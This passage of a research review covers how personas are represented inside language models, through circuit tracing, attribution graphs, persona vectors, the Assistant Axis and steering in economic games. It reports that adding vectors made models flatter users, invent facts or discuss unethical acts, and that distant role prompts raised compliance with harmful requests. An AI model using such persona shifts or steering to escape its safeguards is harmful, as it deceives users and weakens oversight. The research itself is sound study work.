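Patching can show that an attention head carries information about a persona, but not where that information came from or which later components use it. Researchers look for these connections by circuit tracing. They either remove connections until only the necessary ones are left, or calculate how much each internal feature contributed to the next on a single prompt.

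### Knowledge circuits

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed connections between model components to study how models complete facts such as "The official language of France is French". They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, attention heads, MLPs and output. Because of the residual stream, each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, and an edge is one term in that sum. Researchers can remove an edge by setting its term to zero for one receiving component while leaving it in place for all the others.

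For each edge, Yao and colleagues calculated a score:

S = log p(answer, with the edge) − log p(answer, without it)

An edge scores 0.05 if removing it lowers the probability of "French" from 0.40 to 0.38, and 1.39 if the probability falls to 0.10. The program deletes edges that score below a chosen threshold, and the remaining edges form the knowledge circuit.

The researchers then ran each circuit alone. For 14 kinds of knowledge in GPT-2 medium, the circuits had between 92 and 573 edges, less than 10% of the graph. On the facts used to build them, the circuits ranked the right answer among the ten most probable tokens 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model. On new facts, the circuits scored 47% and the full model 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero.

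Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits sometimes did better because other components add noise. The lenient measure could also explain the gains. The largest gain was for the languages of countries (16% to 75%), where a circuit that raises the probability of every common language will often put the right one in the top ten. Some scores also fell sharply, which is not visible in the averages. For example, the score for the colours of fruit fell from 93% to 13%.

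The France example shows how a circuit explains the way important components work together, rather than just listing them. In layer 14, one head attends to the word "language" and adds related words to the residual stream. Another moves information from "France" to the last position, and its output already favours "French". The MLP in layer 17 combines these contributions, which makes "French" the most probable token, and later heads raise its probability further.

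A circuit can also change with the context. When the researchers added an example such as "The comparative form of small is smaller" to the prompt, new heads joined the circuit. Removing these heads cut the score on comparative adjectives from 62.2 to 32.6, while removing random heads cut it only to 58.2. A persona prompt is extra context too, so it might bring in new heads in the same way. But later work on knowledge circuits, summarised in *Pierce the Mists* (2025), has mostly been about facts, including how models learn them in further pretraining and how researchers can edit them.

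### From a fact to an action

Facts suit this method because the right answer is often a single known token. A sociable persona has no right answer, so researchers need a choice that the model makes in one token, such as "talk" or "read". They can then measure how far the persona moves the gap between the two logits:

g = logit(talk) − logit(read)

persona effect = g(persona prompt) − g(neutral prompt)

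Giving each edge its value from a matched neutral prompt is a better way to trace this effect than setting the edge to zero, because it leaves most of the computation shared by the two prompts in place. With zeroing, the resulting circuit would include everything the model needs to understand the menu and name an action, most of which has nothing to do with persona. Suppose g is 1.5 with the sociable persona and 0.5 without it, so the persona's effect is 1.0. If giving one edge its neutral value lowers g from 1.5 to 0.8, that edge accounts for 0.7 of the effect.

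Matched prompts can also separate a persona from its task. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, compared activations for four prompts: a neutral persona with a neutral task, a persona such as Yoda with the neutral task, the neutral persona with a task such as writing a haiku, and Yoda writing a haiku. Subtracting the neutral activation gives a persona effect and a task effect, and their sum predicts the activation for the full prompt:

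predicted h = h(neutral) + persona effect + task effect

Xu replaced the real vector at the last token of the prompt with this predicted one and measured the change in the next ten tokens. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On Gemma-2-2B-IT, a post-trained model from Google with 26 layers, the median divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. The low divergence at layer 6 is weaker evidence of simple addition than it seems, because little of the persona information may have reached the last token by then, and later layers can still get it from the persona text.

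A second test supports this reading. Xu gave the model longer personas and searched its answers for words typical of each persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer. These words appeared in 16 of 24 normal answers, in 14 after the substitution, and in 15 when Xu removed the persona effect from the vector entirely. They appeared in only one answer when the prompt had no persona text. The test can't show that the substituted vector carried the persona, because the words appeared about as often when the persona effect was removed from that vector.

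The reverse experiment also failed. With the persona text removed, inserting the exact activation from the persona run at layer 14 only reduced the KL divergence from the persona's answers from 3.05 to 2.64. Xu concludes that the model keeps attending to the persona text as it writes. A circuit traced at one position can therefore explain the next token but not a whole answer.

### Attribution graphs

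Heads and MLPs are also coarse units of analysis, because each takes part in many unrelated behaviours. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs with features from a transcoder. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the same activation. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

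The model with these replacements is only a rough copy. In an 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore reuse the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise activations from the original model's run, and add an error term for whatever the features miss. The copy's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt.

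An attribution graph is a map of this adjusted copy. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edges have a simple formula:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a "preschool" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "child speaking" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. If the only other edge into the "child speaking" feature contributes −0.5, the total input is 1.5, and the feature becomes active if its threshold is below 1.5.

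A matching output doesn't prove that the copy and the original work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in the original model and checking how later features responded. The later features usually responded as the graph predicted, with some deviations.

The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Standard pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but researchers still have to label and group the hundreds of nodes that remain. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instead uses another language model to label each feature, based on five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. Either way, the few boxes in a published diagram are a heavily edited version of the graph.

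Attribution graphs can also miss part of a persona's influence because they hold attention patterns fixed. A graph records what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Poonia and Jain's patching results suggest that identity words change where some heads attend, but an attribution graph would not trace those changes back to the identity words.

### A preschool student and the square root of 27

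Anthropic applied this method to a persona in the August 2025 *Circuits Updates*. Kauvar (2025) told Claude Haiku 3.5, "You are a preschool student. Answer directly," and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. With no persona, or with a graduate student persona, it correctly simplified the root to 3√3.

The attribution graph for the preschool prompt contained this path:

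"preschool student" → preschool-age children → role-playing a child → "I don't know"

The prompt doesn't mention an age, a child or a lack of knowledge, so the model inferred all three. Some of the role-play features are active on text where a child speaks, and others on text where the Assistant is asked to play a part. The path therefore includes the role as well as the topic of young children.

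The refusal seems to need both a childlike persona and a hard problem. As a preschooler, the model refuses to give the square root of 27 but answers when asked for the square root of 25. A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" is active for 27 but not for 25, and strengthening it on the easier question made a refusal more likely. The feature is also active for 27 when the persona is a graduate student, but the model then answers correctly.

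With no persona in the prompt, Kauvar also strengthened just one of the role-play features, which is active when a child speaks. When asked its age, Haiku normally answers that it is an AI made by Anthropic. With the feature at three times its strength, it answered, "I'm 5 years old!"

This is some of the best evidence that persona words can affect behaviour through a character. The same feature contributed to a refusal in mathematics and changed an answer about age, which would not be expected if the words were linked to each action separately. But the refusal may not depend on this feature. Researchers could check by blocking it while keeping the preschool prompt and seeing whether the model answers 3√3 again. Comparing the prompt with "You are talking to a preschool student" would also help separate the effect of the model's own role from that of the topic.

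Anthropic describes these updates as preliminary. The example covers one persona and one question, and the path is one part of a larger graph. The example also doesn't show whether the model works out the square root and then suppresses it, or never works it out.

### Overlap between persona circuits

Murugan, in *Persona Subgraphs*, which the NeurIPS conference listed in 2025, compared circuits for eight personas in Gemma-2-2B. The measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of features two personas share divided by the number that either one uses:

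J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity between two personas' features averaged 21.3%, and pairs ranged from 15.9% to 27.1%. Each persona had between 620 and 1,369 signature features, concentrated in layers 21 to 24. Jaccard similarity makes the overlap look smaller than many readers would expect. If two personas each use 1,000 features and share 351 of them, their similarity is 21.3%, although each shares 35% of its features with the other.

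Murugan concludes that personas are high-level programs built on shared language processing. The abstract reports that amplifying the signature features reliably changed the model's output. But the low feature overlap could also come from differences in wording. Pirate and doctor prompts contain different words and lead to answers with different vocabulary, and each word can activate its own features. Layers 21 to 24 are close to the output of a 26-layer model, where many features may simply promote particular tokens. Amplifying the features for nautical words would make an answer sound like a pirate's even if those features played no part in setting up the persona.

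Results on ordinary facts make this a serious possibility. In *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, changing only the entities in a prompt about capital cities left about 64% of features in common. The overlap was about 80% to 92% in early layers but only 0% to 50% in late ones, so overlap near the output can be low even without a persona. If the 64% is the share of one prompt's features that also appear in the other, and both prompts have the same number of features, the Jaccard similarity is 47%, well above Murugan's 21.3%. But persona prompts probably differ by more words than these did, so the gap may not be due to personas.

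Murugan's abstract mentions no control comparing paraphrases of one persona. If two descriptions of the same pirate share 25% of their features and a pirate and a doctor share 21%, nearly all the apparent specialisation comes from wording. The case for persona circuits would be much stronger if the two pirate descriptions shared 70%. A better test would also have every persona choose from the same short list of actions, so that differences in the vocabulary of the answers can't lower the overlap.

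*Many Are My Names* (2026) found more overlap between personas. It compared SAE features when the model spoke as the Assistant, played an assigned persona or narrated a story character. The Assistant and the role-play personas shared a core set of features that diverged across layers, while story characters lacked this core. This fits Beckmann and Butlin's suggestion that many personas are roles played by the Assistant. It is also compatible with Murugan's numbers, because personas could share a core and still have many separate features near the output.

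Measuring weights instead of features gives a very different result. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, recorded activations while models processed text typical of a personality. They scored each weight by its size times the average activation feeding into it, then set the low-scoring weights to zero. In Llama-2-13B, the choice of which weights to keep differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average between opposite ends of a Myers–Briggs dimension. The differences were largest for introversion and extraversion, and some other personality types did not produce distinct behaviour.

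This is consistent with the 21.3%. The subnetworks for opposite personalities were bound to look alike because they come from the same weights, and the score depends partly on the size of each weight. The experiment is also weak evidence about persona prompts because it deletes weights, which a prompt cannot do. It does show that a small difference in the network can accompany a visible difference in personality, so the percentage of overlap is a poor measure of how much two agents will differ.

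### Three stages and persona drift

*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a 2026 ICML paper, proposes a more general sequence for role-playing. According to its summary, the model first gathers clues about the requested character, then combines them into a stable intention to play it, and finally turns that intention into words. The preschool example roughly fits this sequence, since "preschool student" leads to the idea of a young child, then to playing one, then to "I don't know". Patching results also fit, because early MLPs enrich the persona word and middle attention layers use it. The persona direction that Izawa and colleagues measured also settled well before the last layers. Murugan's signature features come later in their model, so they may belong mostly to the last stage.

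The same paper uses the sequence to explain persona drift, in which a character returns to the style of a helpful assistant during a long conversation. According to the paper, the persona is often still present inside the model but too weak to overcome the default Assistant. For example, suppose the persona adds 2.0 to the logit of an in-character reply and the Assistant adds 1.5 to the logit of a generic one. With no other influences, the model stays in character 62% of the time. If the persona's contribution falls to 1.2, the model stays in character only 43% of the time, although a probe might still detect the persona easily.

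The proposed remedy is a small adjustment that strengthens the character signal as the model writes. The summary reports better consistency in long conversations and largely unchanged general reasoning, but gives no effect sizes. Better consistency would support the explanation but not prove it, because strengthening the signal could also help if the persona had faded for another reason.

Attention may be one such reason. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that the system prompt loses influence as other text accumulates. Each head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head that spread them evenly would give a 100-token persona half of its attention in a 200-token context but only 5% in a 2,000-token one. Real heads are selective, so the decline may be much smaller.

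Both explanations can be true, because fading attention could make the signal too weak. They differ on the role of the default Assistant persona. In a model without a strong default Assistant, fading attention should make a character less consistent but not more like an assistant. Researchers could check this by running the same long conversations on a base model and its post-trained version, and measuring the attention to the persona text and the strength of the persona direction at each turn.

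Models can drift away from the Assistant as well as back towards it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured activations in models that talked to simulated users without a system prompt. The models stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing conversations but moved away from it in therapy and philosophy ones. The content of a conversation can apparently move a model towards other characters. Theories that treat the context as evidence about the speaker would predict this.

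Some agents hardly drift from their personas. In *ANIMASK*, characters with a persona description averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 for knowledge, relationships and traits, and the typical run showed no decline. Without the description, their behaviour moved away from the persona as the transcript grew. The story may have kept supplying cues about who the characters were, which an ordinary conversation with a user does less often.

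### Following an agent over many steps

No published study appears to have applied knowledge-circuit analysis to an agent with a persona over several steps. The closest work traces a model's written reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate attribution graph for each step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and merges the results into graphs for whole sentences. Neither method was designed to study personas, but researchers could use either at the points where an agent chooses an action.

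Long prompts are a practical obstacle to circuit tracing. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traces how a model writes code, skips prompts longer than 550 characters and keeps at most 8,192 features per graph. One of the 80-word personas in Wang and colleagues' investigation games would nearly reach the character limit before the task began. An agent's context also contains rules, documents and a record of earlier actions.

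Researchers can save effort by tracing only the steps where the persona changes the agent's choice. They could find these steps as *ANIMASK* does, by comparing choices with and without a persona at the same point in a story. For example, a character called Sela waited or approached cautiously without her persona, but investigated and confronted people directly when it was included. To trace this difference, researchers would have to reduce it to a one-token choice, such as "confront" or "wait". They would also need steps where the choices agreed, to check that the proposed circuit has less influence there.

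A persona can affect an agent's second action directly or through what the agent did first. Suppose a sociable agent questions one witness at step one and another at step two. To separate the direct and indirect effects, researchers could run step two with four prompts, pairing a sociable or neutral persona with a transcript in which the agent either questioned a witness or read a file. If the agent's choice depends on the transcript but not the persona, they would need to trace the step-two circuit from the earlier action and the persona's influence at step one.

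## Trait directions extracted from contrasting prompts

Circuit tracing follows a persona's influence through many components, but usually for only one output token. A trait direction summarises that influence as one vector, which researchers can measure or add throughout a whole answer. The vector does not show how the influence passes through the network.

### From contrasting answers to a vector

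In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated a method for finding these directions. It needs only the name of a trait and a short description. A language model uses these to write pairs of system prompts, such as one that demands impolite or harsh answers and another that demands polite ones. The model also writes questions that could bring out the trait without mentioning it. For "evil", one question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

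The model under study then answers the questions with both kinds of prompt. Another model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and researchers discard answers that don't behave as instructed. At a chosen layer, they average the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers and subtract:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To steer the model later, they add a multiple of v to the activation h at each token:

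h → h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative one weakens it.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and that selfish answers averaged (6, 5) and generous ones (2, 2). Then v is (4, 3), which has a length of 5. Researchers can read the direction by projecting an activation onto it:

projection = (h · v) / length of v

For h = (3, 1), the projection is (12 + 3)/5 = 3, which is close to the generous average of 2.8 and far from the selfish average of 7.8. Steering with α = 0.5 adds (2, 1.5), so h becomes (5, 2.5) and the projection rises to 5.5. Unlike reading the projection, steering affects everything the model computes afterwards.

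Projecting an activation onto v and adding v to it can both mislead, because the selfish answers were blunter than the generous ones. If the first number represents selfishness and the second bluntness, an activation of (0, 5) contains no selfishness but still has a projection of 3 onto v. Adding v makes the agent blunter as well as more selfish.

Researchers also differ on which activations to use. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists methods that use the prompt, the answer or both, and that take either the last token or an average over all tokens. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), averages over the answer steered better, but the last token of the prompt showed more clearly which layers would work. Which model writes the contrasting prompts seems to matter less. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors based on prompts from a model with about a billion parameters scored 8.93 on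 a personality benchmark, while a simple persona prompt scored 8.39.

### Predicting and changing a trait

Chen and colleagues focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). They also ran experiments with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

To test whether a trait's vector could detect that trait, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection of the model's activations onto the vector just before the model answered. The projection was higher when the model went on to give an evil, sycophantic or hallucinated answer, so it predicted the behaviour. But the vector might not represent the agent's own character, because a vector that tracked only the request for evil would also predict evil answers whenever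 the model obeyed. A stricter test would keep the system prompt fixed and check whether the projection predicts which questions get the worst answers.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) has a similar limitation because it compared projections with the trait level in the system prompt rather than with the model's answers. The prompts expressed each trait at five levels, and projections rose roughly in line with the level, except for hallucination, where the relationship was weak.

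Steering is better evidence that the directions affect behaviour. Adding the evil vector made the models discuss unethical acts, adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent information. Chen and colleagues also found that subtracting a vector weakened a trait that fine-tuning had introduced, but could also lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding the same vector during fine-tuning limited the change in personality with little or no loss on MMLU. They argue that because the vector already supplied the trait, training no longer had to change the weights to produce it.

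An average over finished answers can control new ones, but in a forum summary of *Persona vectors*, the researchers call the mechanistic basis of this generalisation "unclear". They suspect that a persona is a hidden factor that persists for many tokens, so an agent that has just expressed a trait will probably express it again.

Two small experiments by Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the persona may disappear between replies and return when the model attends to what it wrote before.

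### Traits that steering hardly changes

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested whether changing α can adjust every trait, which would let researchers build any persona by setting a few values. They studied 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, using a language model to score each trait from 0 to 100 with and without steering. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. They called it steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10.

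On Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was neither. On gpt-oss, only 18 were steerable and 29 were natural. The method failed completely for "evil" on gpt-oss, because the model refused to write the evil answers that the subtraction needs.

All nine traits for agents that carry out tasks, such as being curious, collaborative or resourceful, were natural on both models. Steering raised their average scores by only 3.8 points on Qwen and 2.4 on gpt-oss. Persona prompts that ask for such traits may therefore make little difference, because the agent already behaves that way. But Zeng and colleagues only added vectors, so they didn't test whether subtracting one would make an agent less curious. The agents also only answered questions about what they would do, and their actions over a long task might change more.

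When the researchers steered Qwen with two vectors at once, some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other, but this never happened when at least one trait was natural. A character with several unusual traits may therefore be harder to build from vectors than one that stays close to the model's default.

### The Assistant Axis

Persona vectors start from traits researchers choose. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues instead looked for the directions that best separate many characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and answer 1,200 prompts in each role. A judge recorded whether the model fully adopted the role, partly adopted it or stayed out of character. The researchers averaged activations over the answers for each role, treating full and partial role-play separately, and calculated the principal components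 of these averages.

Four components captured 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The components of this persona space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in ordinary chat answers. The rest probably reflects subject matter and sentence structure.

The first component was similar in all three models. Ghosts, bards and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was also at the consultant end, only 3% of the range from the edge. On the other leading components, it was closer to the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined a direction for being the Assistant:

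Assistant Axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average of the role vectors

They also repeated the analysis with 240 traits, using contrasting prompts. The main direction ran from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to traits such as flippant and bitter. This may help explain why some personas have weak effects. "Methodical and thorough", one of the personas in Wang and colleagues' investigation games, describes behaviour close to the Assistant's default. Wang and colleagues didn't measure activations in the games, so the connection is untested.

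A role prompt often leaves the Assistant persona in place. When the researchers told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. This supports Beckmann and Butlin's distinction between a shallow role and a deeper persona, because the same prompt produced either one depending on the model's position along the axis.

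Role prompts alone also moved the models along the axis. In one test, a model answered an unrelated question in a role and then received a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the Assistant, the more often it complied, with absolute correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But models playing a demon complied more often than models playing an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character, so two agents at the same point on it can still be very different characters.

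The content of a user's latest message predicted the position of the model's next answer fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but hardly predicted how far that answer had moved from the previous one (R² of 0.10). The apparent gradual drift in therapy and philosophy conversations may therefore be largely a response to each new message. In one example, a prompt made Qwen an information broker who helped with insider trading. Practical questions then moved it back towards the Assistant, and it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

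The coding conversations, which kept the models near the Assistant, lasted at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers much longer coding-agent sessions with 23 models from ten organisations. Some models drifted substantially in tone and in how they described themselves, either almost immediately or after tens of steps. Others stayed closer to their usual style, and a single reminder largely restored the Assistant's manner. These results measure behaviour, so they don't establish that the agents moved along the same internal axis.

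**Limiting the movement.** Lu and colleagues also set a floor for the projection, a method they call activation capping. If v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the floor, each activation becomes:

h → h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

With a floor of 5, an activation with a projection of 3 moves two units towards the Assistant, while one with a projection of 7 stays the same. Unlike ordinary steering, this method changes an activation only when its projection is below the floor.

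Applying the floor to eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a malicious persona. It did not lower overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using these same evaluations, so results on new prompts might be somewhat worse. With the floor, Qwen still accepted the information broker role, but it refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A floor of this kind could therefore make agents with different personas refuse more of the same requests while keeping their distinct roles.

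### When trait directions appear in training

Gemma's base model had nearly the same main persona directions as the post-trained version. But the base model only processed answers that the post-trained model had written, so the shared text may explain part of the similarity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because the base model in that study wrote its own text.

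The researchers studied 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which are copies of the model saved during pretraining. Base models aren't trained to follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex as malicious or kind and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do. They then calculated vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. At earlier checkpoints, the model wrote incoherently or failed to express the traits, so the directions may have existed before the method could find them. Traits developed at different rates. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour was barely steerable by the end of pretraining.

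Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished, post-trained model. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training draws on characters from pretraining. However, the early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). Results on a second model, Apertus-8B, were similar overall, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect after post-training.

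Moskvoretskii and colleagues also calculated an evil vector from each of three kinds of text: descriptions of Alex, dialogues and stories. The vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet eight of the nine combinations of vector and test format showed a significant increase in evil. The increases were moderate; the description vector, for example, raised the average score from 1.6 to 14.4 out of 100. The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. Sadism was rare with the dialogue vector, and retaliation after a challenge was more common with the description vector.

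This makes it misleading to speak of a model's single evil direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) explains that a single direction would be enough if the model had accurately learned the odds of a concept against its opposite, because every direction that makes the concept more likely would then be parallel. The three evil vectors are not close to parallel. Either the model has not learned those odds accurately for evil, or each vector also contains something specific to its kind of text, as the selfish vector in the two-number example contained bluntness.

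### Searching for prompts that produce an internal change

Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, but persona prompts have to produce their effects through text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered activation exactly. This is because prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so they can reach only isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector almost always moves the activation to somewhere between those points.

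Mishra and colleagues conclude that no real prompt produces steered behaviour. Their proof does not establish this, because it concerns activations, and two different activations can lead to the same answer. Their searches on three models, which are more relevant in practice, found no prompt whose activations closely matched the steered ones, but covered only a small fraction of possible prompts.

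A prompt might still match a steered activation along one direction. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, searched for prompts that do this. Their method, RESGA, starts with a difference-of-means vector v for an unwanted trait and looks for a prompt t that moves the activation e(t) in the opposite direction:

score = −(e(t) · v) / length of e(t) − λ × (average improbability of the prompt's tokens)

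The first term rewards prompts that point away from the trait. The second penalises text to which the model assigns low probability, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The search keeps 100 prompts of eight tokens each. In each of 1,000 rounds, it calculates which token replacements would probably raise the score, tries some of them and keeps the best prompts. A variant called SAEGA builds v from 20 sparse-autoencoder features.

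In a sycophancy test, the models chose between agreeing and disagreeing with a user's opinion. The table shows how often they preferred the sycophantic answer. Saini and colleagues treat 50% as neutral.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Instruction written by a person | 70.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Steering vector | 54.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
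| RESGA | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| SAEGA | 49.8% | 50.0% | 70.7% |
| Search with a random direction | 74.1% | 84.6% | 81.5% |

The random direction had little effect, so the success of the search depends on the trait vector and not just on adding eight unusual tokens. But a score of 50% doesn't prove that a model has become honest, because a model that ignored the question and guessed would get the same score.

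Some prompts seem to work by a similar shortcut. The sycophantic answer was often labelled A, and certain RESGA prompts contained the letter "b", which made the model more likely to answer B. SAEGA prompts had broader effects, making words such as "Yes" and "Agree" less likely and words such as "However" more likely, which is closer to a real change in attitude.

### Prompts without a readable meaning

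Saini and colleagues acknowledge that most of their effective prompts are not coherent. One SAEGA prompt against hallucination in Llama was "bob Ancat example, Cat theyena". A RESGA prompt against sycophancy was readable but irrelevant: "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,". If text like this can move a model away from a trait, a prompt doesn't need to describe a character to change behaviour.

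The search produced more readable prompts when it started from a sensible sentence. With the instruction "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully", the error rate was 71.2%. The search changed this to "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", and the rate fell to 51.7%. The two prompts mean nearly the same thing to a human reader, so the drop must depend largely on something else, such as the stray word "question" or the missing "respectfully".

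These examples are evidence against the claim that prompts affect models only through their meaning. They are weaker evidence about ordinary persona prompts, because the search specifically targets exceptions. Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 7 × 10⁴⁰ prompts of eight tokens, so at least some meaningless ones would probably have a strong effect. The search also matches only a projection, and very different activations can have the same projection, so an incoherent prompt might reduce sycophancy through a different mechanism than an instruction to be honest.

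Researchers could compare the two prompts in open-ended conversations, where the model has no answer letter to copy. If the incoherent prompt made the model behave like an honest character, the model should also give franker feedback on a user's essay and admit uncertainty more often.

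## Steering decisions in economic games

Steering experiments often use another language model to judge how evil or flattering an answer sounds. Economic games don't need a judge because the agent's action is an amount of money or a choice between two moves. Researchers can also randomise persona and situation separately. If male and female agents play under each version of the rules about equally often, a difference in their average gifts can't come from the rules.

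A game's rules determine which motives an agent's offer reflects. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) measures altruism with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. A selfish agent might offer half to avoid rejection. In a dictator game, the recipient can't reject the split, so a gift is better evidence of generosity. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) uses the dictator game with several neutral rewordings of each prompt, so that its results depend less on any one wording.

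In games like these, Palmer (2025) found that most models preferred equal splits. Steering vectors and changes in framing, such as hiding the social context, reliably moved models towards maximising their own payoff, while persona prompts had less effect. Palmer describes the models' preferences with the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a standard model of how much people dislike inequality. For a player who has more than the other, it is:

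value = own money − b × (own money − other player's money)

Each dollar given away costs the player $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so giving is worthwhile only if b is above 0.5. A player with b = 0.4 gives nothing, and one with b = 0.6 gives until both have the same amount. If a model's decisions roughly follow this formula, a small internal change can raise its gift from nothing to half the money.

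### Vectors for gender, age and the rules

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play 1,000 dictator games. The agent could give the other player up to $20, and giving $10 left both with $30. For each game, Ma randomised the agent's gender, its age (20 to 60), whether it could also take up to $20 from the other player, and whether the two would meet afterwards.

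The agent also had to calculate how much each player would end up with, and it did so correctly in 571 games. It could choose any amount, but it gave half in 371 of these games (65%) and nothing in the other 200. It never took money, even when the rules allowed it. The analysis therefore looks at whether the agent gave anything.

For each variable, Ma calculated a difference-of-means vector at every layer, such as the average for female agents minus the average for male agents. Because the other variables were random, their effects should roughly cancel out. The next step removes any remaining overlap with them. For age, the formula is:

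v(gender without age) = v(gender) − [v(gender) · v(age) / (length of v(age))²] × v(age)

Suppose activations had two numbers, with a gender vector of (2, 1) and an age vector of (1, 0). Their dot product is 2 and the age vector has length 1, so the formula subtracts 2 × (1, 0) from the gender vector and leaves (0, 1).

Ma also calculated a decision vector, the average activation when the agent gave $10 minus the average when it gave nothing. Projecting the gender vector onto it keeps only the part that lies along the decision:

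p(gender) = [v(gender without age) · v(decision) / (length of v(decision))²] × v(decision)

If the decision vector is (3, 4) and the gender vector is (0, 1), the decision vector's length is 5 and the dot product of the two is 4. The projection of the gender vector onto the decision vector is therefore 4/25 × (3, 4), or (0.48, 0.64). Ma steered the agent by adding the projection, multiplied by α, to the residual stream at one layer. A positive α should strengthen the influence of a female persona on giving, and a negative one should weaken it. Ma added only the projection because the rest of the gender vector might change the agent's style or reasoning without changing how much it gives.

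### How the variables line up with the decision

In *Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (Ma, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, the vector for the rule about taking money had by far the largest dot product with the decision vector, even after overlap was removed. The gender vector was moderately aligned with the decision vector, but its dot product was tiny. The age vector was closely aligned with the decision vector in the first two layers and much less so afterwards. The vector for the prospect of meeting the other player became more aligned with the decision vector in later layers.

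This ranking fits the prompt experiments in which the situation mattered more than the persona. The dot products also grew from layer to layer. Ma interprets this as influence accumulating through the network, but longer vectors in later layers could also explain it, as they could for the distances that Cintas and colleagues measured.

Another problem with the decision vector is that the decision was not randomized. If the rules allowed only giving in 70% of the games where the agent gave money and in 40% of those where it did not, subtracting the two averages would leave 30% of the rules vector in the decision vector. The two vectors would then align even in layers where the model had processed the rules but not begun to decide. Age's early alignment could have a similar cause. Calculating a separate decision vector for each version of the rules would remove much of this overlap.

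### What the injections changed

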